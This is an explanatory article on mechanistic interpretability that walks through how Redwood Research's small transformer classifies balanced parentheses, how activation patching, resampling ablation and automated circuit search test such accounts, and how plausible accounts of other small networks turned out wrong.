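# Finding an algorithm in a small transformer by inspection and verifying it with resampling tests

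## Small transformers, algorithms and resampling

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. People design the training procedure but don't write these computations, which develop as training adjusts the network's numerical weights until the outputs are correct. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare recovering the computations to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code.

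Finding and verifying a network's algorithm is most manageable in a small transformer, a miniature version of the networks behind today's language models. A researcher inspects the trained network until she can propose an algorithm. She then tests it by swapping parts of the network's internal activity between inputs that the algorithm treats alike and checking whether the answers stay as good as before. The best documented case is *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of four posts from 2022 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. One of its two test cases is a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, as (()) is and )( is not.

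### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. In a language model, a token is a word or a fragment of one. The parenthesis classifier has a vocabulary of five tokens: the two parentheses and markers for the beginning, the end and padding. The network first converts each token in the sequence into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. Two kinds of component then update these vectors, layer by layer.

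Attention heads move information between positions. For each position *i*, a head computes a set of weights over all positions *j* that it can draw on, and the weights add up to one. It then mixes the vectors at those positions accordingly:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position *j*, and $A_{ij}$ is its weight, which the head computes by comparing the vectors at *i* and *j*. The learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and in what form. In most language models, the head can copy to a position only from that position and earlier ones, but in the parenthesis classifier it can also copy from later ones. The other kind of component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), applies the same nonlinear function to each position's vector separately, so it moves no information between positions.

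Neither kind of component overwrites the vector that it takes in. Each adds its output to it, and the running total at a position is the residual stream. At the end of the network the total is

$$x^{\text{final}} = e + \sum_{\ell,h} a_{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell} m_{\ell}$$

with *e* for the embedding, $a_{\ell,h}$ for the output of head *h* in layer *ℓ*, and $m_\ell$ for the output of that layer's MLP. The parenthesis classifier has two heads in each of its three layers, so the vector from which it takes its answer is a sum of ten terms: one embedding, six head outputs and three MLP outputs. Researchers count layers and heads from zero, which makes head 2.1 the second head of the third layer.

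This structure is usually hard to see in program code, because the code stacks the results of a layer's heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that cutting the matrix into one block per head gives the same result as running the heads independently and adding their outputs. The effect of one term still depends somewhat on the others, because transformers normally rescale the stream before a component uses it (layer normalisation), and the scale depends on the whole vector. Elhage and colleagues fold most of this step into the neighbouring weights and leave the varying scale out of their analysis.

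Since the stream adds up everything that came before, the input to any component splits exactly into the outputs of all earlier components. This lets a researcher draw the network as a computational graph, in which nodes are computations and edges show which results feed into which. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, each component has an edge to every component in all later layers, not only the next one. A researcher can change what passes along a single edge, say from head 0.0 to head 2.0, and leave the rest of the computation as it was.

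The researcher can also choose how to draw the graph. The nodes are usually heads and MLPs, but they can be single neurons. For one hypothesis, Redwood Research kept three heads separate and grouped everything else that reaches the classifier's output into one node. A researcher can split a component too. If *f* is her guess at what an MLP computes, she can rewrite MLP(*x*) as *f*(*x*) + (MLP(*x*) − *f*(*x*)) and treat the guess and its error as two nodes. The only condition is that the redrawn graph must be extensionally equivalent to the original, meaning that it gives the same output on every input in the domain.

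### What "implements" means

A network that classifies parentheses correctly gives the same answers as every correct algorithm for the task, so a claim that it implements a particular algorithm has to be about the steps between input and answer. Philosophers faced this problem long ago with brains and computers. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts that early accounts required only some mapping from the states of the physical system to the states of the computation that made their steps match. A series of "triviality arguments" persuaded many that this requirement was too weak, because with a free enough choice of mapping, almost any object would count as computing almost anything.

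Two toy circuits from the same work help separate three claims that people tend to conflate when they use the word "implements". The first circuit takes four bits. It computes $B_1$, which is 1 if the first two bits are equal, and $B_2$, which is 1 if the last two are equal. Its output C is 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal. The second circuit computes the final answer in a single step, in a node $D_2$, and C copies $D_2$. It also has a node $D_1$ that computes whether the first two bits are equal, but no node takes $D_1$ as input.

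Both circuits give the same C on all sixteen inputs. Both also contain the intermediate value, since $D_1$ always equals $B_1$, so recordings of the second circuit would show a perfect correlation with that value. But flipping $B_1$ flips C, while flipping $D_1$ leaves C unchanged, so only the first circuit uses the value to compute C.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Running the network on fresh inputs shows whether the outputs match. To test whether information is present, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the network's internal numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such studies, mostly between 2016 and 2019, catalogued a wide range of information inside networks, and it advises care about what to conclude from presence alone. Showing that the network uses the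 information requires intervening in the network.

Geiger and colleagues put the demand about use into a formula. Let *L* be the network and *H* the algorithm, and let Run give the values of all variables once a computation has finished. The algorithm is then a faithful abstraction of the network if

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every permitted intervention *i*, where τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's and ω translates interventions on the one into interventions on the other. Tampering with the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then tampering with the algorithm.

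Whether a circuit implements an algorithm still depends on which translations are allowed. Geiger and colleagues point out that a one-to-one recoding, which defines $B_2$ as whether $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal, turns their second circuit into the first. If such recodings are allowed, the circuit with the dead-end node implements the two-step algorithm after all. The right definition is still disputed, and *Parasite Features* (2026) lists several competing ones, some of which allow the algorithm's variables to be hidden in the network in encoded form. In practical work, it helps to name the parts, because a claim like "this node carries the result of comparing the first pair, and the output depends on it" is much easier to refute than "this network compares pairs of bits".

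The parts of an algorithm are harder to identify in a trained network than in a diagram. Even in a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand to follow the first circuit, no single unit holds $B_1$. One unit computes max(0, $x_1 - x_2$), another computes max(0, $x_2 - x_1$), and $B_1$ is true when their outputs are equal. The designer of that network knows where to look for $B_1$. But when a network learns such a task by training, its weights give no insight into whether it implements the algorithm, according to *Causal Abstraction* (2023).

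### Ablation and resampling

An activation is a component's output on a particular input. For a head or an MLP, it is a vector of numbers. The loss measures how wrong the network's prediction was. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so it is about 0.1 for a probability of 90%, 0.69 for 50%, and 4.6 for 1%. The parenthesis classifier has an average loss of 0.0003 on randomly generated strings, which corresponds to a probability of 99.97% on the correct label. Ablation means replacing an activation with something else and measuring how the loss changes.

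A town library can illustrate the version of resampling that matters here. One clerk reads each application for a library card and passes a slip to a second clerk, who issues or refuses the card. Somebody proposes that the slip conveys only whether the applicant lives in town. To test this, we replace each resident's slip with that of another resident chosen at random, do the same among non-residents, and count the second clerk's mistakes. If the proposal is right, the clerk will make no more mistakes than before. If the slip also records unpaid fines, and the second clerk acts on those, cards will start going to the wrong people. Papers that the proposal treats as irrelevant can be replaced with those of any applicant, resident or not.

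Resampling ablation replaces a component's activation on one input with the same component's activation on another input from the dataset. Other research groups call this an interchange intervention or activation patching. The two older methods are setting the activation to zero and setting it to its average over the dataset.

Redwood Research argues for resampling on the grounds that when people say a component doesn't matter, they usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task. The stronger claim, that the network makes no use of the component at all, would call for a test with enormous numbers, which would wreck almost any network. Even when a component carries no relevant information, later components may depend on its output having its usual size and spread. Setting the output to zero removes that size and spread along with the information. Using the mean has a similar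 fault: if a component only ever outputs +1 or −1, the mean may be 0, which never occurs in normal running. Resampling uses an activation that the component produces on another input, so only the link to the present input is lost. The protection is incomplete, because activations from different inputs can form a combination that no single input would give.

### Why small models and solved tasks

An algorithm is easier to find and verify when the task has a simple known solution. For example, anyone can check a string of parentheses by reading along it and counting the nesting depth, so the researcher has a short list of intermediate values to look for. She can also generate as many labelled strings as she likes, which matters because each swap in a resampling test needs a second input that shares the relevant property with the first. Ordinary text may not contain such an input. Redwood Research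 gives the example of a passage with particular names at particular positions, which probably appears only once in a large web corpus.

Redwood's researchers chose such tasks so that they could work on finding a clear and complete explanation, and validating it carefully, without the added difficulties of large language models. Even small networks are hard to explain. Elhage and colleagues studied only transformers with at most two layers (GPT-3 has 96) and left out the MLPs, with which they had had much less success. A researcher who knows a solution to the task and expects to find it in the network will also readily see signs of it.

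Researchers, including those who did this work, disagree about whether success at this scale will carry over to larger networks. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the Redwood sequence, later said in a comment on it that he thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy scale, and that he did not expect interpretability research to do so.

### How the two-stage method arose

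Redwood's team studied the parenthesis classifier before it had a systematic way to test its conclusions. In that first, unpublished study, the researchers inspected the model with whatever tools seemed useful and described in words what its heads and MLPs do. The team later developed causal scrubbing, a quantitative test, and this description was one of the first explanations they tested with it.

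Most interpretability papers at the time used their own methods to test their findings. To find where GPT-2 stores facts, Meng and colleagues replaced the activations of the relevant neurons and observed that the model behaved as though an altered fact were true. Olsson and colleagues offered six lines of evidence about induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue repeated sequences. Nanda and Lieberum set to zero the frequencies that, on their account, a network used for modular addition. Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside their proposed circuit with averages. These checks are sensible, but nobody could compare results from different ones. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier version of the Redwood sequence, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues add that the usual ablations show which components matter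 but tend not to show what information each one handles.

Redwood's larger complaint was that a reader had to understand both the interpretation and the phenomenon in depth, and then use judgement. The team wanted something closer to property-based testing in software, where a program checks a stated property automatically. Researchers at Stanford had been developing similar formal tests since 2020, and they ran into a limit that also applies to Redwood's method and is the reason inspection has to come first. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that somebody has to work out which hypotheses to test, and that with the wrong ones the real structure may go unnoticed.

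The field has been slow to develop common standards. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) found that most studies used ad-hoc evaluations, and Barez and colleagues describe the field's standards as still evolving.

After inspection in the parenthesis study, the researcher turns her informal account into a formal hypothesis with three parts: a model graph G of the network, an interpretation graph I that describes the proposed algorithm in human-readable steps, and a correspondence c that matches the variables of I to the nodes of G that carry them. A program can use these to work out which swaps should be harmless, carry out many of them at once, and measure the loss. If the loss goes up, she looks for the part of the account that is wrong or too vague, revises it and runs the test again. She then has to interpret the score, which is harder than it sounds, and choose further checks for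 the errors that swapping cannot expose.

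## Finding a candidate algorithm by inspecting the model

The parenthesis classifier has only six attention heads and three MLPs, so one person can inspect all of it. Its input consists of a marker at position 0, up to 40 parentheses starting at position 1, an end marker, and padding that the heads ignore. The network's answer comes from the vector at position 0, which starts out the same for every string. Only attention heads can move information between positions, so they must bring everything the answer depends on to position 0 by the last layer.

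Redwood's team trained the network on 100,000 labelled strings. About 92% were random strings with an even number of parentheses. Such strings are rarely balanced, so the team raised the share of balanced ones to about 26%. The rest were special cases, such as strings of odd length, and tricky strings that had fooled other models. The classifier struggles with the tricky strings, and the team tried to explain only its performance on the random ones, where it is 99.99% accurate. The explanation may not hold for other kinds of strings.

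### Algorithms that could solve the task

One way to check a string by hand is to delete every adjacent matching pair and repeat until no such pairs remain. The string is balanced if nothing is left. This takes as many rounds as the deepest nesting, which can be 20 levels in a string of 40. A three-layer network has little room for that many sequential steps.

Counting is a better fit, because a head can draw on many positions at once. The usual method appears in arena-in-12-weeks' *Understanding models trained on small tasks*, an unsigned course page about a classifier of the same design. It reads the string from left to right, adding one for each open parenthesis and subtracting one for each close parenthesis. The string is balanced if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. For (()()) the counts are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. Reading from right to left works just as well if close parentheses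 add one and open parentheses subtract one.

Counting from the left and counting from the right always give the same verdict, but the intermediate values can differ. For (()((), the count from the left runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, so the only fault is that the count doesn't end at zero. The count from the right falls to −1 at the third parenthesis. A researcher therefore can't tell from a network's outputs which way it counts, but she may be able to tell from its activations.

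Chan and colleagues concluded that the classifier counts from the right, probably because it gives its answer at the left end. They describe the running count as an elevation that starts at zero, rises at each close parenthesis and falls at each open one. A string passes the count test if the elevation is back at zero after the leftmost parenthesis, and the horizon test if the elevation never falls below zero. A balanced string passes both. They call this a natural algorithm and note that the language models Codex and GPT-3 wrote something similar when asked.

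Their account of the model departs from this algorithm in two ways. One is that it uses proportions. A head's attention weights add up to one, so it computes averages more readily than sums. Let $p_i$ be the share of open parentheses in the part of the string from position *i* to the last parenthesis. In a string of *n* parentheses,

$$\text{elevation}_i = (n - i + 1)(1 - 2p_i)$$

The elevation is zero exactly when $p_i$ is 0.5, and negative exactly when $p_i$ is above 0.5. The count test becomes $p_1 = 0.5$, and the horizon test becomes $p_i \le 0.5$ at every position. (One sentence in the write-up has a string failing when $p_i$ is *below* 0.5. That is a slip, and the formula beside it is correct.)

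The other departure is that the account adds a check that the string starts with an open parenthesis, and combines this with the count test into the count( test. The added check is logically redundant. If a string has equal numbers of each parenthesis and starts with a close one, the rest of it has too many open ones, so it fails the horizon test at position 2. For example, $p_2$ is 2/3 in )((). A programmer would leave the check out, but the team included it because of what they saw in the model, which is some reassurance that they weren't just reading a textbook solution into the network.

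Here are the proportions for two strings of six parentheses.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First string | ( | ) | ( | ( | ) | ) |
| $p_i$ | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Second string | ( | ( | ) | ) | ) | ( |
| $p_i$ | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first string, `(())`, starts with an open parenthesis, has $p_1 = 1/2$, and has no $p_i$ above $1/2$, so it passes both tests. The second, `(()))(`, also passes the `count(` test, but it ends with an unclosed open parenthesis, so $p_6 = 1$ and it fails the horizon test there.

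### What head 0.0 computes

Heads in layer 0 are the easiest to analyse, because only the embeddings come before them. Such a head gives each pair of positions a score, then converts the scores into weights. The score depends only on the token and position that receive information and the token and position that supply it, so a researcher can tabulate every possible score without running the model.

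Redwood's team found that in head 0.0, when the receiving token is an open parenthesis, the score is almost the same whether the supplying token is open or close. The weights then depend only on the position and the length of the string. The team plotted them as a grid with a row for each receiving position and a column for each supplying one. Most of the weight lay on and above the diagonal, in an upper triangular pattern. Each position therefore draws mostly on itself and everything to its right, in roughly equal amounts. The rest of the weight is spread fairly evenly over earlier positions.

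An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information, but not what it copies. To find that out, the team took each token's embedding, in the rescaled form the head receives, and multiplied it by the head's matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$. The result is the vector the head would write if it attended to that token alone. The team compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors for open parentheses pointed in nearly the same direction at every position, with a similarity of at least 0.994 to their average, $\bar h_{\text{open}}$. Those for close parentheses had a similarity of at least 0.995 to theirs, $\bar h_{\text{close}}$. The similarity between the two averages was −0.995, so the head writes in almost exactly opposite directions for open and close parentheses.

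Together, the two findings give the head's output. If position *i* attends equally to itself and everything after it, a share $p_i$ of its attention falls on open parentheses and the rest on close ones. The head then writes approximately

$$p_i\,\bar h_{\text{open}} + (1-p_i)\,\bar h_{\text{close}} = \frac{\bar h_{\text{open}} + \bar h_{\text{close}}}{2} + (2p_i - 1)\,\frac{\bar h_{\text{open}} - \bar h_{\text{close}}}{2}$$

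The first term on the right is the same for every string and is small if the two vectors nearly cancel. Only the second term, which the team called $\phi(p_i)$, varies. It always lies along one line, and its sign shows whether $p_i$ is above or below one half. For the string (()))( it is zero at position 1 and has its largest possible value at position 6.

This is the strongest part of the informal account, since it comes from the weights and makes a numerical prediction about an activation. It rests on two approximations. The team ignored attention to the begin and end markers, which they found made no noticeable difference, and attention to earlier parentheses, which turned out to matter and later led them to an adjusted proportion. The finding about scores also covers only positions that hold an open parenthesis. Those positions are enough for the algorithm because the elevation falls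 only at open parentheses, so it must first drop below zero at one of them. A string whose first parenthesis is a close one has already failed the count( test.

### From proportions to an answer

Attention can average, but each of the two tests has a yes-or-no result, which the team believes the MLPs in layers 0 and 1 compute. At position 1, these MLPs turn the proportion into the result of the count( test, and at every position they turn it into the result of the horizon test for that position. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 both copy the count( result from position 1 to position 0. Head 2.1 gathers the horizon results from all positions. It attends mostly to positions where the test failed, and from those it writes an "unbalanced" signal at position 0.

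In this account, when the model processes the string `(()))(`, head 0.0 writes roughly nothing along its line at position 1 because the open and close parentheses cancel out. The MLPs record a pass there, and heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy it to position 0. At position 6, head 0.0 attends only to the final open parenthesis and writes strongly in the open direction. The MLPs record a failure, head 2.1 attends to position 6 and copies the failure to position 0, and the classifier outputs "unbalanced".

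The explanation is coherent, but the evidence for its middle steps is much weaker than the evidence for head 0.0. The team didn't say which neurons perform the thresholds, and they called their explanation of what reaches head 2.1 "especially vague". The course page on the sister model, where each MLP has 56 neurons, reports that some neurons' activity tracks the elevation but cautions that this doesn't show the network needs them. arena-in-12-weeks also rates the evidence for the count branch as stronger than that for the horizon branch. A reader could easily miss these differences in evidence, because a verbal account can give a guess as much space as a well-supported step.

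### The attribution plot

If the account is right, head 2.0 should push the answer towards "balanced" when a string passes the count( test and towards "unbalanced" when it fails. Head 2.1 should do the same for the horizon test. This prediction doesn't depend on how the MLPs work.

Chan and colleagues checked this by attribution, which estimates how much a component's output contributes to the answer. They couldn't read the contribution off directly, because the last layer normalisation rescales the whole vector at position 0. Instead they wrote the answer as $f(a_{2.0} + y)$, where $a_{2.0}$ is the output of head 2.0, *y* is the sum of everything else, and *f* is the final normalisation and readout. The attribution of head 2.0 on a given string is

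$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[f(a_{2.0} + y')\big]$$

where $y'$ comes from other strings chosen at random. This is the answer that the head's output would lead to on average if the rest of the vector had nothing to do with the string.

They computed this for heads 2.0 and 2.1 on many random strings and plotted each string as a point, with head 2.0 on the horizontal axis and head 2.1 on the vertical. If each head performed its test perfectly, the points would form four clusters, one in each corner.

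| String | Predicted for 2.0 | Predicted for 2.1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both tests | balanced | balanced | as predicted |
| Fails only count( | unbalanced | balanced | as predicted |
| Fails only horizon | balanced | unbalanced | 2.0 pointed to "unbalanced" for about half |
| Fails both tests | unbalanced | unbalanced | 2.1 sometimes pointed to "balanced" |

Two of the four groups therefore contradicted the account before any formal test. Strings like (()))( pass the count( test, so head 2.0 should not have flagged them as unbalanced, but it often did. It must respond to something besides that test. The team later found some initial evidence that head 1.1 detects certain horizon failures and copies that information to position 1, where head 2.0 would read it. Head 2.1 misses some horizon failures in strings that also fail the count( test. Many of these strings end in an open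 parenthesis but have far more close parentheses overall.

The plot mostly shows agreement, with the balanced strings where they should be. Strings that fail only the horizon test are rare in the random data, so the mistakes about head 2.0 affect few points. However, these strings best distinguish "head 2.0 performs the count( test" from "head 2.0 detects most unbalanced strings". When failures of the two tests usually occur together in a dataset, a head that mixed the tests would look much the same as one that didn't.

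The same plot supports the redundant check on the first parenthesis. When the team coloured the points by the plain count test, many strings that passed it still had a negative value for head 2.0. These were the strings that start with a close parenthesis. Colouring by the count( test separated the points more cleanly. The results for head 1.0 were similar.

arena-in-12-weeks has a comparable plot of 3,604 strings for its version of the classifier. There too head 2.0 responds mainly to unequal counts and head 2.1 mainly to horizon failures, with enough overlap that the page calls it "a division of labor rather than a clean one-head-per-rule split". That plot leaves out strings that start with a close parenthesis, so it could never have revealed the check on the first parenthesis. Somebody who worked only from it would arrive at a slightly different account and see nothing in the plot to correct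 it.

This kind of attribution also measures only a component's direct contribution to the answer. Head 0.0 could have an attribution near zero and still be essential, because on this account it affects the answer only through later components.

### Patching one component at a time

Everything so far came from examining the model's weights or recording its activations, without intervening in it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the field's move from visualising attention to intervening on heads as a paradigm shift.

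The simplest intervention is to patch a single component, using the resampling described earlier but with inputs the researcher chooses. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish exploratory patching, which looks for the parts involved in a task, from confirmatory patching, which tests a finished hypothesis by changing many parts at once. Their example of confirmatory patching is causal scrubbing. To explore, the researcher chooses two similar inputs, copies one component's activation from the run on the first input into the run on the second, notes how the answer changes, and repeats this for every component.

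Patching only picks out components that handle the difference between the two inputs, so the choice of inputs determines what she can find. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the sentence is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from its Italian translation locates the components that track the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates those that handle the landmark. For the parenthesis model, the two strings in the table above are a useful pair because they have the same length and both pass the count( test. If the account is right, exchanging the outputs of head 2.1 should change the answer, but exchanging those of head 2.0 should not. A pair that differs in both tests couldn't separate the two heads.

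The result can also depend on which of the two runs receives the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda use "noising" for putting an activation from a corrupted input into a normal run to see whether the behaviour breaks, and "denoising" for putting an activation from the normal run into the corrupted one to see whether the behaviour returns. The parenthesis task shows why the direction matters. Suppose the normal input is the balanced string `(())` and the corrupted one is `(()(()`, which fails both tests. On the team's account, the answer "balanced" requires a pass on both. Noising head 2.1 introduces a horizon failure, which should be enough to change the answer. Denoising head 2.1 removes the horizon failure, but the outputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 still indicate a failed count, so the answer should stay "unbalanced" and head 2.1 would look irrelevant.

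When either of two components is enough, noising one has no effect because the other still works, but denoising reveals both. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 might behave like this, since both supposedly carry the count( result. In larger models, some heads become active only when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head still showed up but looked much less important than it was.

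Denoising can also make a late component look like the whole mechanism. Its saved activation already includes the effects of every earlier component, so restoring it alone may recover the right answer. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large pieces, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, then patching single components, and finishing with path patching, which changes a single edge. Path patching could show whether head 0.0 affects head 2.0 only through the MLPs or also directly. Patching the whole of head 0.0 can't distinguish between these cases.

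Redwood's team patched one position at a time in the parenthesis model and looked for a pattern in the inputs that caused problems. They found that the end marker's position carries information about the last parenthesis to head 2.1. The algorithm doesn't require this, so it's unlikely that anyone would have looked for it.

A sweep of patches shows the researcher which components matter for certain pairs of inputs but, like the usual ablations, not what those components compute. If head 2.1 matters for the pair in the table, it might be performing the horizon test or only detecting that the string ends in an open parenthesis. She can choose further pairs to distinguish these hypotheses, but only once she has thought of both.

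### Automated circuit search

With whole heads and MLPs as nodes, the parenthesis classifier's graph has 52 edges, few enough for a researcher to test one by one. GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, has about 11,600 by the same count, or about 32,000 if the graph separates the three uses that each head makes of its input (two for computing its attention weights and one for what it copies). In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) observed that researchers tend to follow the same routine when they look for a circuit, meaning the part of the graph responsible for a behaviour. The researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a measure of success, decide how finely to divide the network, and then patch repeatedly to remove whatever isn't needed. The team's algorithm, ACDC, automates the patching.

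ACDC starts with the full graph *G* and works backwards from the output. At each node it tries removing each incoming edge, which means replacing what passes along that edge with its value on a corrupted input. Let *S* be the graph that remains so far and *S′* the same graph without the edge in question. The edge goes for good if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, S') - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, S) < \varepsilon$$

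Here $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the reduced network's output probabilities are from those of the original, and ε is a threshold the researcher sets. A higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand. GPT-2 Small uses one of these circuits to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. For this circuit, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which the earlier researchers had also found, and these included all five types of component in the circuit. ACDC was less reliable elsewhere, tending to miss components that work against the right answer. Its results also varied with the measure of success, the corrupted inputs and, in one case, the order in which it tried the edges.

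ACDC's results on two tiny transformers are particularly relevant to the parenthesis model. Researchers had compiled both networks from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. One network computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are the letter x, which is close to what head 0.0 seems to do with open parentheses. ACDC did poorly on both networks when it replaced activations with those from corrupted inputs, but it recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros, which Redwood had argued against. So even in a tiny network with a known program, the choice of replacement can make the search return the wrong circuit.

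A search can also return a circuit when the network doesn't contain one. As a control, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC and two alternative methods on networks whose weights they had reset. All the methods did much better on the trained networks, but the two alternatives also had some success on the reset ones, which suggests that they are somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist.

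Newer methods fill some of the gaps. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) learns a gate for each head and sorts the heads into those that help with a task, those that interfere and those that make no difference. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traces the signals that cause a head to attend to one token from another. In the parenthesis model, that would mean looking for the signals that make head 2.1 attend to the positions that fail the horizon test, which is the weakest part of the informal account.

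A researcher still has to work out what the parts do. Conmy and colleagues describe their work as finding an outline of an algorithm rather than verifying one, and they leave the researcher to interpret each node's function. On the parenthesis classifier, a successful search might return the edges from head 0.0 through the MLPs to heads 2.0 and 2.1, but it wouldn't reveal that these edges carry a proportion.

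### What the account must contain

Inspection is complete when the informal account is specific enough that particular parts of it could be wrong. For the kind of test that Chan and colleagues designed, the researcher must name the components that matter, and so claim that the rest don't. For each component, she must name the property of the input that its output represents, defined precisely enough that a program could compute it for any string. "Head 2.0 looks at the count" is too vague to determine whether )(() passes. She must also state which components use the result, and at which positions. Each connection in her proposed algorithm must exist in the network, so she can't claim that head 2.0 takes its input from head 2.1, which is in the same layer.

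She doesn't have to say how an activation encodes its property. For example, she can claim only that head 0.0's output at position 1 represents whether the string passes the count( test, though she may add, as Redwood's team did, that the proportion lies along a certain direction. The proposed algorithm also doesn't have to be correct for the task. If she thinks the network relies on a shortcut that fails for some strings, her account should include the shortcut, which implies that the network will get those strings wrong.

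## Why a convincing account can be wrong

A researcher's account can be specific and fit every plot she has made, yet still describe an algorithm that the network doesn't run. She has seen only part of the network's activity, mostly on inputs like the training data, and she usually knew at least one way to solve the task before she started looking. Studies of other networks show how researchers make this mistake and which observations would have corrected it.

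### Information that the network doesn't use

One of the toy circuits described earlier has a node that holds a correct intermediate value but passes it to nothing. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found something similar in trained transformers. Their networks extract a single digit of a number in a chosen base. Each prompt gives a number *N* from 0 to 999, a base *B* from 2 to 30, and a digit position *D*, counted from zero at the right. The correct answer is

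$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down and "mod *B*" means the remainder after division by *B*. In base 16, for example, 100 has the digits 6 and 4, because it equals 6 × 16 + 4. For *D* = 1 the formula divides 100 by 16 to get 6.25, rounds this down to 6, and leaves a remainder of 6.

The formula suggests a four-step algorithm: compute the power $B^D$, divide, round down, and take the remainder. Three ten-layer networks, trained from different random weights, averaged 99.83% accuracy on pairs of *N* and *B* absent from their training data. Darade and Thorat then trained linear probes to predict each intermediate value from the networks' activations and scored them by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the mean.

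Probes at the position in the prompt that holds *D* recovered $B^D$ at layer 0 with an $R^2$ of 1.00, and the quotient at layer 2 with 0.96. The final answer was easiest to recover at layer 9, near the output, with 0.94. Predicting the same values directly from *N*, *B* and *D* gave only 0.25 for the power and 0.50 for the quotient, so simple correlations with the input couldn't explain the probes' success. The right quantities seemed to appear in the right order, and many researchers would have taken this as good evidence for the staged algorithm.

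Interventions contradicted this account. Darade and Thorat replaced what the output positions read from the *D* position, at every layer, with what they would have read there on a second prompt. If the output positions read the quotient there, using a second prompt with a different *N* should change the answer. For example, if the first prompt asks for the second digit from the right of 100 in base 16, which is 6, and the second asks for the same digit of 200, which is 12, the patched network should answer 12.

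In the experiment, patches from prompts that differed only in *N* or only in *B* never changed the answer. When the prompts differed only in *D*, the network gave the second prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The signal from the *D* position therefore specifies which digit to output, while the quotient that the probes found there has no effect along this route.

A search for a smaller sufficient circuit supported this finding. The resulting circuit kept about a fifth of the attention connections and still reached 93.40% accuracy. In it, *N*, *B* and *D* travel to the output mostly by separate routes. Darade and Thorat rule out the staged computation only along the route where the probes made it look most likely. They didn't work out how the output positions combine the three numbers, so they don't claim that the networks never compute the formula.

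The same kind of patching could show whether the related parenthesis classifier uses its elevation-tracking neurons. A researcher would swap those neurons' activity between strings with different elevations and check whether the classifier's answer changes.

### Different algorithms for the same task

Even when a network uses the quantity a researcher has found, it may use it in an unexpected way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that learn modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They found that modest changes to a network's settings or initial weights could lead it to learn a different algorithm, even when the training data stayed the same. Some networks ran more than one algorithm in parallel.

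Both of the algorithms in the title begin by placing the numbers around a circle, with *a* at the angle *wa* for some fixed *w*. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two points:

$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa + \cos wb\\ \sin wa + \sin wb\end{pmatrix} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos \frac{w(a+b)}{2}\\ \sin \frac{w(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

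On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and doubling that angle gives the sum, 6. The midpoint between 7 and 11 lies in the direction of 9, and doubling that gives 18, which is also 6 on a clock. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can determine the sum from the line. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other, like 3 and 9, because their midpoint is the centre. A network can compensate by using several circles with different values of *w*.

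A plot of the embeddings shows a circle for both algorithms. An earlier, well-tested account of a modular addition network describes the Clock, so a researcher who saw the circle in a new network could easily assume she had found the same algorithm. She could tell the two apart by plotting the network's score for the correct answer against *a* − *b*. The score doesn't depend on this difference for the Clock, but for the Pizza, the score from that circle shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of it, because the factor in front of the last vector shrinks.

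### What attention patterns show

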